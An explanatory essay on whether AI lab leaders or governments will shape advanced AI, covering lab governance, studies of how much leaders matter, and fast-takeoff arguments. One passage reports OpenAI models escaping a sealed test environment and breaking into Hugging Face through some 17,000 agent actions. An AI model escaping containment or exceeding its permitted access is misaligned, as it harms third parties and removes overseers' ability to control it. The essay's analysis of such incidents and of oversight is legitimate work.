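# Whether governments or AI labs will decide how advanced AI turns out, and how much their leaders' character matters

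## What is in dispute, and who decides about advanced AI today?

A few companies, called frontier labs, train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI under Sam Altman, Anthropic under Dario Amodei, Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, Meta under Mark Zuckerberg and xAI under Elon Musk. All five are American or have American owners. A lab leader is the person who makes the final decisions at a lab, usually the chief executive. States, meaning national governments with their agencies, courts and armed forces, have legal and physical power over the labs, and each state has a head of government.

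People disagree about whose choices will determine whether the world avoids catastrophe from advanced AI, whether humans keep control, and how widely they share power afterwards. One view is that if very powerful AI comes soon and improves fast, the choices and character of a few lab leaders will do more to determine whether the outcome is good or bad than the choices of presidents and prime ministers. The opposing view is that states take over whatever becomes decisive for their security, so lab leaders will end up taking orders from governments.

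Both views appeared in a March 2025 TIME article comparing the beliefs of AI lab leaders. TIME judged that, with the Trump administration apparently uninterested in regulation, the decisions of private leaders "matter more than ever". In the same article, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said he thought some chief executives were beginning to feel a loss of control. He called this an "Oppenheimer moment", referring to the film scene in which military authorities take the atomic bomb away from the scientists who built it.

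Who should decide is a separate question from who will. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician whom Common Dreams quoted in November 2026, wants democratic government to set the agenda instead of Big Tech. One can agree with him and still predict that the labs will decide. His complaint implies that they are deciding now.

### Two questions inside one claim

The claim about lab leaders combines two questions. The first is whether labs or governments will make the decisive choices, and the second is whether someone else in the same post would have chosen differently. Answering one does not answer the other, as four invented cases show.

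- A new model does badly on a safety test a week before launch. No law forbids the release and the chief executive has the last word. One plausible holder of the job would launch, another would wait. Here the lab decides and the person matters.
- The test result is the same, but three rivals will launch equivalent models that month. Anyone who waited would lose the customers, then the investors, then the job, so every plausible chief executive launches. The lab still decides, and it hardly matters who leads it.
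- A president can lawfully order a lab to hand a model to the armed forces. The advisers disagree. This president signs the order, and the losing candidate would have refused. The state decides and the person matters.
- A hostile power's AI starts breaking into nuclear command systems. Every agency recommends taking command of the labs, and any president would agree. The state decides, whoever leads it.

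The case of the three rivals is plausible. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TIME that AI teams had repeatedly had to cut corners to launch before a competitor.

Evidence that labs are powerful does not by itself show that their leaders' character matters. The leaders must also differ and have room to act on their differences. Their statements differ a good deal. Musk put the chance of human "annihilation" by AI at 20%, while Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, said the biggest risk could be missing out. Zuckerberg wants to spread the technology widely through open-source models, and Hassabis has called for international institutions like CERN, the European physics laboratory. It is much harder to establish whether any of them would act differently if they had the same model and the same rivals behind them.

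### Timelines, takeoff and AI in late 2026

The claim about lab leaders depends on the timeline and the speed of takeoff. A timeline is the time left until AI can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it; a fast takeoff lasts months, a slow one many years. The length of one doesn't determine the length of the other. AI might reach human level in 2028 and then need fifteen years to get far past it, or it might reach human level only in 2045 and be far past it by the following summer.

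The usual reason to expect a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, and those better systems do the research even faster. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the company's stock market prospectus that its core business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

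By July 2026, AI agents, models that carry out long chains of actions on computers, could do serious damage that nobody had asked for. That month OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, said around 700 agents took part and carried out more than 17,000 separate actions over a weekend. OpenAI has since classed its model Astra as having "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level on its own scale. In mathematics, an Anthropic researcher claimed in November to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the field's most famous open problems, with help from the company's model Claude. Common Dreams reported the claim as unverified.

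Forecasts range from within a year or so to never. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", by which he meant AI far beyond the best human minds in virtually every field, and that the coming year would strongly affect what follows. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, said the US Congress had "maybe a year" to act. In early 2025, Altman and Musk expected that within four years AI would do most work that needs only a laptop, and Musk expected AI smarter than all humans combined in around 2029 or 2030. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein sees no risk of superintelligence at all and worries about the people who control today's systems.

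People also disagree about takeoff, or at least about how much of it is a matter of choice. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* covers a July 2026 plan from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's six authors, wants the development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Most forecasts with early dates come from people who run or have worked at a frontier lab. Their forecasts deserve attention because they have seen the unreleased models, but also some skepticism because many of them gain when the world takes their product seriously.

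### Who holds authority inside the labs

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect directors, directors hire and fire the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business. The labs depart from this in different ways.

xAI is the simplest case. It now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which listed on the stock market in June 2026. According to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*, Musk went into that listing with roughly 85% of the votes, thanks to a class of shares that carry ten votes each. He is also chairman and chief executive, and removing him without his support is nearly impossible. Holders of less than 3% of the stock cannot even sue. In 2025 Musk had said of Tesla, his car company, that he wanted enough control to steer it but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy". SpaceX has no such safeguard.

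Meta and Google also gave their founders extra votes before going public. Meta's founder, Zuckerberg, still runs the company, so Wang can warn about superintelligence, but Zuckerberg has the final say on what Meta does about it. Pichai runs Google, and Google DeepMind is a division of it, so Hassabis reports to Pichai and has authority over a release only as long as Google leaves it to him.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and on paper a nonprofit still controls it. Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public mission alongside profit. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the ownership at that date as 26% for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees and other investors. The Foundation's control comes from special rights to appoint every director of the company and replace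 them at any time, not from its stake. Its Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release, even of a model that passes the company's own risk thresholds, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*. On safety questions, the company's directors may not consider the stockholders' financial interests.

In practice Altman has more discretion than this suggests. An internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. All the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

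Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain. Outsiders don't know which models were involved or why the committee made the requests, so they cannot tell whether it has ever stopped a release that Altman badly wanted. The committee's members are all part-time, and the critics found no public sign that it has its own staff.

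The power to remove Altman has had one real test. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, but staff revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had voted him out left. OpenAI may itself go public in 2027, and its critics want it to confirm that the Foundation would keep its rights if that happens.

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83, raised $81.3 billion and ended the day worth about $2 trillion, by the reckoning of Bond (2026), in *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading*. The listing gave the company public shareholders and gave those shareholders very little say. As The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) sets out, two special shares outrank theirs:

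- The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC, hold one share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters. That includes the election of three of the seven directors.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, holds one share that elects the other four directors.

Anthropic created the trust before its listing. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company argued that its legal form permits directors to serve the public but makes them accountable only to stockholders, and that the trust should fill that gap. The founders' share, which came with the listing, is directed by a majority of the seven, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Unlike Musk, Amodei therefore needs three colleagues on his side, and four of them can outvote him.

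The trust could remove Amodei only indirectly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it can elect and remove directors, who would then have to dismiss him. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is a serious limit, because staff and a chief executive on the same side defeated OpenAI's board in 2023.

If fewer than three founders remain in the LLC for 90 days in a row, the founders' share lapses after a 450-day transition, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If advanced AI arrives soon, that will be too late to matter. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing explicit requiring Anthropic's management to defer to its board on whether to release a dangerous model. Frazier also called the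 choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", so the question of character remains but applies to the trustees.

### What labs and states can each decide

A lab decides what model to train, how large to make it and when to stop training. It decides how much money, staff and computing power go to safety, and how its employees use a model before anyone outside the lab has seen it. It chooses the values it trains into the model, including which requests to refuse and whose instructions come first. It also has release authority, the power to decide whether to make a model available and to whom.

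Amodei openly claimed these powers on listing day. In remarks reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said Anthropic would pace training and deployment for as long as safety required and would not bend to "either business or political pressure". The business pressure is considerable. The Tech Portal puts the company's purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, at about $895 billion. Mowshowitz had also read the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic will not slow frontier development unless the whole industry does.

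Lab leaders also do not make all of their labs' decisions. Weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to the test in question and advised that stopping it "was not required".

States have blunter tools, and most of them stop or compel things:

- Law can forbid a kind of AI or set conditions on it. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would ban superintelligence outright. US states count here too, since the attorneys general of California and Delaware extracted OpenAI's safety commitments.
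- Export controls determine which countries may buy advanced chips, and Washington has stretched them to models. In June 2026 it imposed them on Anthropic's Fable 5, as Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reported.
- Procurement lets a state attach terms to its money. A lab can refuse the terms, as Anthropic did when it pushed back against the Pentagon over autonomous weapons.
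- Emergency powers let a government give companies orders without waiting for a new law.
- Force is the last resort. Data centres stand on some state's territory, and no lab has an army.

A state that has all these tools may still not use them. In June 2026 a contributor to Just Security argued that the US government had declined to regulate the most powerful labs but still needed them, and so remained "at their mercy". The export controls on Fable 5 came the same month, and Anthropic staff flew to Washington to negotiate.

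## How can one measure how much a leader matters?

The US export controls on Fable 5 show that the government can act against a lab, but they don't show whether a different president would have imposed them. Political scientists have debated such questions for decades, and economists have tried to quantify how much leaders matter.

### The act and the person

People who say that a leader changed history may mean either of two things, and the political scientist Fred Greenstein (1967) gave a test for each in *The Impact of Personality on Politics*. The test for action dispensability is whether the result would have been the same without the leader's act, and the test for actor dispensability is whether someone else in the same post would have acted the same way. A leader's character explains a result only if the result depended on the act and other people in the post would not have done it.

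The philosopher Sidney Hook, whose book *The Hero in History* (1943) Greenstein cites, used the legend of the Dutch boy who plugs a leaking dike with his finger. The boy's action saves the town, but any other boy would have saved it just as well. Similarly, when a president takes command of the labs during an AI attack on nuclear command systems, the action matters, but any other president would have done just as well.

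According to Greenstein, a person's actions are most likely to change events when the situation is unstable enough for one person to reshape and that person is well placed and skilled. Personal differences show most in ambiguous situations, which may be entirely new, too complex to take in, or full of contradictory signals. Decisions about a model with capabilities no earlier model had are often ambiguous in all three ways.

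Greenstein also suggested a rough way to apply the test of the person, which is to imagine how the other *available* actors would have performed in comparable circumstances. For example, we would have to compare Sam Altman with people who could really have ended up in his job.

A contributor to Good Authority, a political science site, explains that a leader's character matters least when decisions are either routine or extremely urgent. In routine business, leaders are interchangeable. When "the room is on fire", as the political scientist Robert Jervis put it, everybody runs for the door. Most hard decisions fall between these extremes, when several courses of action look reasonable.

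### Why nobody can rerun a decision

A leader mattered if someone else would have chosen differently in the same situation. This test is much harder to apply than to state, because we can never observe what someone else would have done. *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?* (Jervis, 2013) discusses this problem.

An obvious way to measure how much a leader matters is to compare them with their successor, but the successor faces different circumstances. Lyndon Johnson sent American ground troops into Vietnam in 1965, and John F. Kennedy never did. Reviewers of Elizabeth Saunders's book *Leaders at War* for ISSF, a forum on international security, noted that by 1965 Johnson faced choices that Kennedy had not faced two years earlier. Kennedy might have sent troops too if he had faced the same choices.

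Leaders also aren't chosen at random. Frightened voters may choose a hawk, and a struggling company may look for a chief executive who cuts costs. If war or layoffs follow, both the leader's character and the circumstances that led to the choice would predict them.

Another substitute is to reason through what the losing candidate would have done. Scores of books and conference papers argue that Al Gore would not have invaded Iraq if he had won the 2000 US presidential election, because the war depended on the neoconservatives around George W. Bush. The political scientist Frank Harvey studied the same history and concluded that Gore would in all probability have felt compelled to go to war too, according to *Ideology, Realpolitik, and US Foreign Policy*, an essay that reviews his book. The magazine of the University of Virginia's Batten School describes the majority view as being that Gore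 would have given diplomacy more time. Since people disagree about one of the best documented decisions of the century, there is little reason to expect that a decision made by a few people inside a lab will be easier to analyze.

Some scholars have concluded that individuals aren't worth studying, because the pressures of international rivalry, domestic politics and institutions outweigh their influence, or because each leader is too distinctive to generalize from. In a well-known 2001 defence of studying leaders, Byman and Pollack called their colleagues both too modest and too arrogant. One can also measure how much results differ across a large number of leaders, instead of studying a single case.

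### Share of variance

This approach needs a measure, and the usual one is the share of variance: the fraction of the spread in possible outcomes that is due to who holds a given post. An invented example with two posts shows how it works. Let Y be the outcome of advanced AI on some scale from bad to good, and suppose that

Y = aL + bG + e

L is a characteristic of the lab leader, such as caution, and G is the same characteristic of the head of government. The numbers a and b are the two leaders' leverage, meaning how far the outcome moves when L or G rises by one unit. Everything else, including luck, goes into e.

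L and G vary because different people might hold the posts. Statisticians measure this spread with the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. The variance is the standard deviation squared. If L, G and e are independent of one another, the variance of the outcome is the sum of three pieces:

Var(Y) = a² × Var(L) + b² × Var(G) + Var(e)

Suppose the head of government has twice the leverage of the lab leader, but the plausible heads of government are much more alike than the plausible lab leaders are.

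| | Leverage | Spread (standard deviation) | Contribution to variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab leader (L) | 2 | 1 | 2² × 1² = 4 | 40% |
| Head of government (G) | 4 | 0.25 | 4² × 0.25² = 1 | 10% |
| Everything else (e) | | | 5 | 50% |

The lab leader has half the leverage of the head of government but accounts for four times as much of the variance. An actor can therefore be decisive and still explain very little of the variance, if every plausible holder of the post would do the same thing.

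The result is sensitive to the spread, because the formula squares it. Doubling the spread of G from 0.25 to 0.5 would raise the head of government's contribution from 1 to 4 and give each leader a share of 31%. So a claim that lab leaders matter more than presidents needs an estimate of how much plausible presidents differ, and people who make the claim seldom give one.

The spread of L also depends on whom one counts as a plausible leader. It may be small among Altman and the other people whom OpenAI's board might have appointed, but it is larger if one includes everyone who might have founded a leading lab in 2015. Both comparisons are legitimate, but people arguing about lab leaders can use different ones without noticing.

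The formula leaves out any connection between the two posts. If a cautious president's officials press lab leaders to be cautious, L and G move together, and the variance gains an extra term, 2ab × Cov(L, G), which can't be credited to either leader alone. The lab leader's leverage, a, also depends on what the state does, because the lab leader's caution hardly matters once the state has taken command of the lab. The speed of AI progress may change a and b too, by leaving one side less time to act. The 40% and 10% figures are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the real numbers for AI.

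### What happens to a country when its leader dies?

For other kinds of leader, researchers do have measurements. Ideally, they would remove leaders at random and see what changes. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) uses the closest historical equivalent, deaths in office from illness or accident, because their timing has little to do with recent economic growth. Elections and coups are unsuitable because voters tend to remove leaders when the economy is bad, and fast growth makes coups less likely.

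Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 leaders who held office in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 of whom died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, since a failing economy can give an assassin a motive. They could use 57 of the other 77 deaths. For each, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They then tested whether the change was larger than changes in the same country's growth at other times.

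The variance of changes in growth was 31% higher around leaders' deaths than usual. From this, Jones and Olken calculated that a leader one standard deviation better than average, which means better than about five in six others, raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. After a decade, the country would be about 16% richer than it would have been under an average leader. Growth did not rise or fall on average after a death, because some successors were better and some worse.

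In some cases, growth changed dramatically after a leader died. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and then grew by 2.4% a year. Jones and Olken caution that any one of these changes may be a coincidence, so they relied on the whole sample. The evidence from that sample is good but not overwhelming. Chance alone would produce an effect this large about 6% of the time according to one of their tests, and about 2% according to another.

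The effect came almost entirely from autocracies. For the 29 autocrats, a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. For the 22 democratic leaders, growth changed no more than usual. Constraints seemed to matter among the autocrats too. Jones and Olken found strong effects for the nine who ruled without political parties and none for the fifteen who had parties to deal with, though these groups are very small.

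Jones and Olken's "Do Leaders Matter?" concludes that leaders matter where institutions are weak. It says that democracy might have stopped Samora Machel of Mozambique, but might also have stopped Deng Xiaoping, whose reforms followed Mao's rule.

However, a death in office only allows a comparison between a leader and a particular successor. When Harold Holt, the prime minister of Australia, drowned in 1967, his successors came from his own governing coalition, whereas the opposition would have taken over if he had lost an election. Jones and Olken point out that their test finds no effect if successive leaders are alike, even if each has a great deal of influence. Their result for democracies may therefore mean either that democratic leaders have little leverage (a small b in the formula) or that their replacements resemble them (a small spread of G).

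### How much of a leader's record is noise?

Although leaders matter in general, it is hard to tell which ones were good. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate how much each national leader since 1950 contributed to economic growth. For 602 of the 646 leaders with at least three years in office and complete data, they could not distinguish the effect from zero.

One way to measure a leader's effect on economic growth is borrowed from research on schoolteachers, which estimates how much a teacher adds to pupils' test scores. The method first removes the growth that the leader's country shared with the rest of its region in the same year. It then compares what is left with growth under the country's other leaders, and shrinks the result toward zero. It shrinks the result most for leaders with short tenures in countries with erratic growth, because a few lucky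 years could explain their apparent success.

Average economic growth under a leader was a nearly useless measure of the leader's own contribution. For each extra percentage point of average growth, Easterly and Pennings's best estimate of that contribution rose by only 0.17 points. In simulations, where they knew each leader's true contribution, judging leaders by average growth produced errors twice as large as assuming that all leaders were equally good.

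Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, comes top of their ranking, which fits his reputation, but many of the other results are surprising. Deng is not among the leaders with a clear effect, partly because growth in China was so erratic and partly because it was also high under most other Chinese leaders. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon appear among the worst, in part because the method compares the US with Europe, which was growing quickly. Emílio Médici of Brazil appears among the best, although his finance minister often gets the credit for the boom of those years. Easterly and Pennings admit that their method doesn't give enough credit to leaders like Deng or Nelson Mandela, who may have changed their countries permanently. If later leaders also benefit from the change, the method attributes the growth to the country instead of the leader who caused it.

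Their estimates can be used to calculate the share of variance in yearly growth for real leaders. The middle columns show standard deviations of that growth, in percentage points. The last column shows the leader's share, calculated by squaring those figures and dividing the leader's part by the total.

| Countries | Leader | Country | Noise | Leader's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.33 | 0.65 | 4.58 | 8% |
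| Autocracies and countries in transition | 1.35 | 0.72 | 4.99 | 7% |
| Established democracies | 1.04 | 0.42 | 2.62 | 13% |

Leaders differ somewhat more in the autocracies, as Jones and Olken would expect, though the gap could be due to chance. Yet leaders account for a smaller share of the variance there, because everything else varies so much more. A large share can mean either that leaders make a big difference or that little else varies.

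The share also grows with the length of the period, even though the leaders are the same. In a single year, a leader accounts for 8% of the variance in growth. Over six years under the same leader, good and bad luck partly cancel out, and the share calculated from the same figures rises to about 31%. Over ten years it reaches 41%.

### Chief executives

Company leaders are a closer match for lab leaders, and there are far more of them to study. The results are also more disputed.

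*Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) followed about 500 top executives who had worked for at least two large American companies. If an executive's old company borrowed heavily, and the new one started to do the same when the executive arrived, the habit probably came from the executive. The study found such personal styles in investment, borrowing, acquisitions and cost-cutting, and some executives were associated with higher profits at each company they worked for.

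The weakness of this design is that boards choose whom to hire. A board that has already decided to buy other companies will look for someone with experience of doing so. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, therefore looked at chief executives who left because of death, illness or ordinary retirement, rather than because the board had planned a change of course. They found no unusual shift in company policy afterwards. This suggests that part of what looks like an executive's style is the board's choice of strategy.

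Quigley and Hambrick (2015) asked whether chief executives had become more important. Using data from 1950 to 2009, they divided the variance in the performance of American public companies among the year, the industry, the company and the chief executive. They estimated that the chief executive's share roughly doubled between the first twenty years and the last twenty.

Fitza (2014) had already objected that chance produces much of the effect that such studies measure. Suppose that profits are pure luck and that every chief executive serves five years. Luck doesn't fully cancel out in five years, so some executives will have a good average and others a bad one. The variance of these averages is one fifth of the variance of a single year's profits. A researcher who splits up the variance in the simplest way would therefore attribute about 20% of it to executives who had no effect. Fitza concluded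 that chance could account for most of the effect found in earlier studies.

Quigley and Graffin (2017) replied with a statistical model that, like Easterly and Pennings's method, allows for luck in short tenures, and found that the effect was still well above chance. Fitza replied the same year that most of it was chance. The size of the effect remains in dispute, so it would be a mistake to apply any single percentage from this literature to AI.

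*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) used Danish hospital records to compare companies' results in years when their chief executive spent time in hospital with their results in other years. Because the chief executive was the same in both, differences in which companies hire which leaders didn't distort the comparison. Profitability and investment fell when the chief executive was away. The effect was larger in growing companies and in industries that depend on skilled people, which describes AI labs fairly well. The researchers found no similar effect when other senior executives were in hospital.

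This is good evidence that chief executives do something useful, but much weaker evidence that their character matters, because the study compares a chief executive at work with one who is off sick. Any competent chief executive might be missed just as much. In Greenstein's terms, the study is about whether the act matters, whereas Bertrand and Schoar were trying to find out whether the person does.

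### Leaders who skipped the usual selection

In *Indispensable* (2012), Gautam Mukunda offers a theory for predicting which posts have a wide spread among plausible leaders. Most organizations put future leaders through a long series of promotions, elections or appointments. Along the way, people who know them well remove the ones who are too strange, too reckless or too original. The survivors, whom Mukunda calls filtered, resemble each other, so it makes little difference which of them gets the top job.

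Unfiltered leaders reach the top by a shorter route, through inheritance, sudden fame, a crisis or a company of their own. Nobody has had much chance to weed them out, so they are more likely to be unusually good or unusually bad. Mukunda's favourite example is Abraham Lincoln, who had served a single term in Congress. William Seward, the rival he beat for the Republican nomination in 1860, had been governor of New York and a senator for years. Mukunda argues that Seward would have handled the secession of the Southern states very differently.

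To test the theory, Mukunda sorted US presidents by how long they had held senior political office and compared the result with historians' rankings. The unfiltered presidents clustered near both the top and the bottom, as he had predicted. The test is suggestive, but it covers only about forty cases, and historians who rank presidents already know how things turned out. Countries may also be more willing to choose an outsider in turbulent times, when any president would end up looking either great or terrible.

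The mechanism is still plausible, and it would apply to AI labs because founders such as Musk and Zuckerberg appoint themselves, whereas a prime minister has usually spent many years in a party that could have blocked their rise. If Mukunda is right, the spread of L should be larger than the spread of G in most countries. The US presidency fits less well, since a famous outsider can win it without having held office.

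### From growth and profit to AI

The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that leaders matter more when little constrains them. It fits the evidence from autocracies. Similarly, Horowitz, Stam and Ellis argued in *Why Leaders Fight* (2015) that a leader's background helps to explain decisions to go to war and often matters more in autocracies, as Serwer (2016) notes in his review, *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*. By this standard, a chief executive whom shareholders cannot remove, such as Musk at SpaceX, has more room for personal choice than one whom a board can dismiss. But Jones and Olken measured constraints such as parties and legislatures. A lab leader may have no effective board and still have four competitors a few weeks behind, and none of these studies shows how much such competition constrains a leader.

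Growth figures are often too noisy to show whether a president was any good, even over fifteen years. Two or three years of releases without a disaster therefore can't show much about a lab leader's judgment, and neither can a single disaster.

The kind of result these studies measure does not carry over to advanced AI. Growth and profit are measured every year, and a bad decision usually shows up in time for someone to correct it. When Machel's successor moved Mozambique toward markets and peace, the economy recovered. The decisions that worry people about advanced AI cannot be reversed, and they are so rare that no researcher has a sample of 57 of them.

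Jones and Olken also looked at armed conflict, which is closer to what matters here, and found no change after leaders' deaths. They added that wars are so rare that they might well have missed an effect. Their later paper, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), used a better test. It compared assassination attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed, often for reasons as trivial as the path of a bullet. A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. Whether one person lived or died changed how some countries were governed for years, which is some evidence that individuals can affect lasting results as well as growth rates, though successors could still reverse the change.

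The share of variance explained by leaders can mislead when the outcome is a rare catastrophe. Suppose half the plausible lab leaders would run a 10% risk of catastrophe and the other half a 20% risk, for an average of 15%. The outcome is either 0 or 1, so its variance is 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.1275. Each kind of leader's risk is 0.05 from the average, so the choice between them contributes 0.05², or 0.0025, to the variance. That is only about 2% of the total, even though the riskier kind of leader doubles the chance of catastrophe. For such outcomes it is better to measure how much the risk changes from one plausible leader to another, and to treat the share of variance as a separate question.

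A country has one head of government at a time, so the growth studies could treat each leader's effect separately. But there are several AI labs, and the outcome may depend on whichever is least careful. If each of five labs independently had a 10% chance of being led by someone reckless, the chance of at least one reckless leader would be 41%. Replacing the leader of another lab would not reduce the danger from the reckless one. All these studies report averages over many leaders, which would not capture this risk.

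## Why would fast progress leave the decisions to lab leaders?

The argument about speed is an argument about leverage. A head of government has far greater powers than any chief executive. But if AI improves fast enough, a lab leader may make the decisive choices before the state gets around to using those powers. The argument has five premises:

1. The choices that settle the outcome fall in a short decision window, the time between the first clear signs of decisive AI capability and the point after which nobody can change the outcome.
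2. The lab sees the capability first, often before release.
3. States react slowly.
4. Few people inside the lab can block its leader.
5. Early choices, such as the values that a lab trains into its models, are hard to reverse.

All five have to be roughly true for fast progress to leave the decisions to lab leaders. A slow government can still take control if it has enough time, and a lab leader's quick decision hardly matters if a government can undo it a year later.

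### Is the window short?

The main reason to expect a short window is that AI has begun to do AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

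The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

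This doesn't show that recursive self-improvement has taken hold. A doubled pace could be the start of it, or it could be a boost that levels off. There are several reasons for caution:

- METR's estimate from benchmark scores ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one does the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny.
- Anthropic employees who used the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, as The Indian Express reports. The models are improving only about twice as fast. Either the employees overestimate the help they get, or most of it is lost between one person's work and a better model.
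- Humans still direct the research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

On the other hand, METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress.

The report had a large effect on forecasters. The best-known fast scenario is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) published through the AI Futures Project. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Several of the same people now calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress.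 They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Their forecasts have changed a great deal, though. At the start of 2026 the group expected superintelligence around 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In August its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the group now believes has happened. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that people are starting to expect superintelligence that year. A short window is a serious possibility, but nobody knows its length to within a factor of three.

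Some outcomes may also remain changeable for longer than others. If humans lose control of AI, they may never regain it, whereas how people share power could remain in dispute for decades. The first premise is therefore stronger for catastrophe than for the distribution of power.

### What the lab sees first

The acceleration METR measured came from models Anthropic had not released, three of which had finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

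METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration of the company's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

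Outsiders cannot fully check METR's work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that publishing what drives the acceleration would show other labs how to go faster. He may be right, but the secrecy also keeps officials and legislators from judging the danger for themselves.

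A defender of state power can answer that a government doesn't need a lab's permission to learn what it is doing. It can demand documents, send inspectors, listen to employees who leak, or spy. A lab's head start matters little if the White House learns everything a week later.

That depends on whether the state has made such arrangements beforehand. METR started work on 12 August and published on 5 November, even though the company cooperated throughout. A government that relied on the published report would have learned of the acceleration almost three months after the work began. Secrecy also affects parts of a state differently, since a lab may brief the president's staff and tell Congress nothing.

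### Slow states

A legislature can take years to pass a law. An agency then has to hire people who understand the technology, and companies may challenge its rules in court. The US government hasn't tried very hard to shorten this process. According to KSL, the Trump administration has instead encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

Simulation games give this premise some support. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies in an imaginary AI race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 of these games and includes slow government among the patterns it describes. The evidence is weak because a game's designers decide how quickly each side can act, and a player has less at stake than a president.

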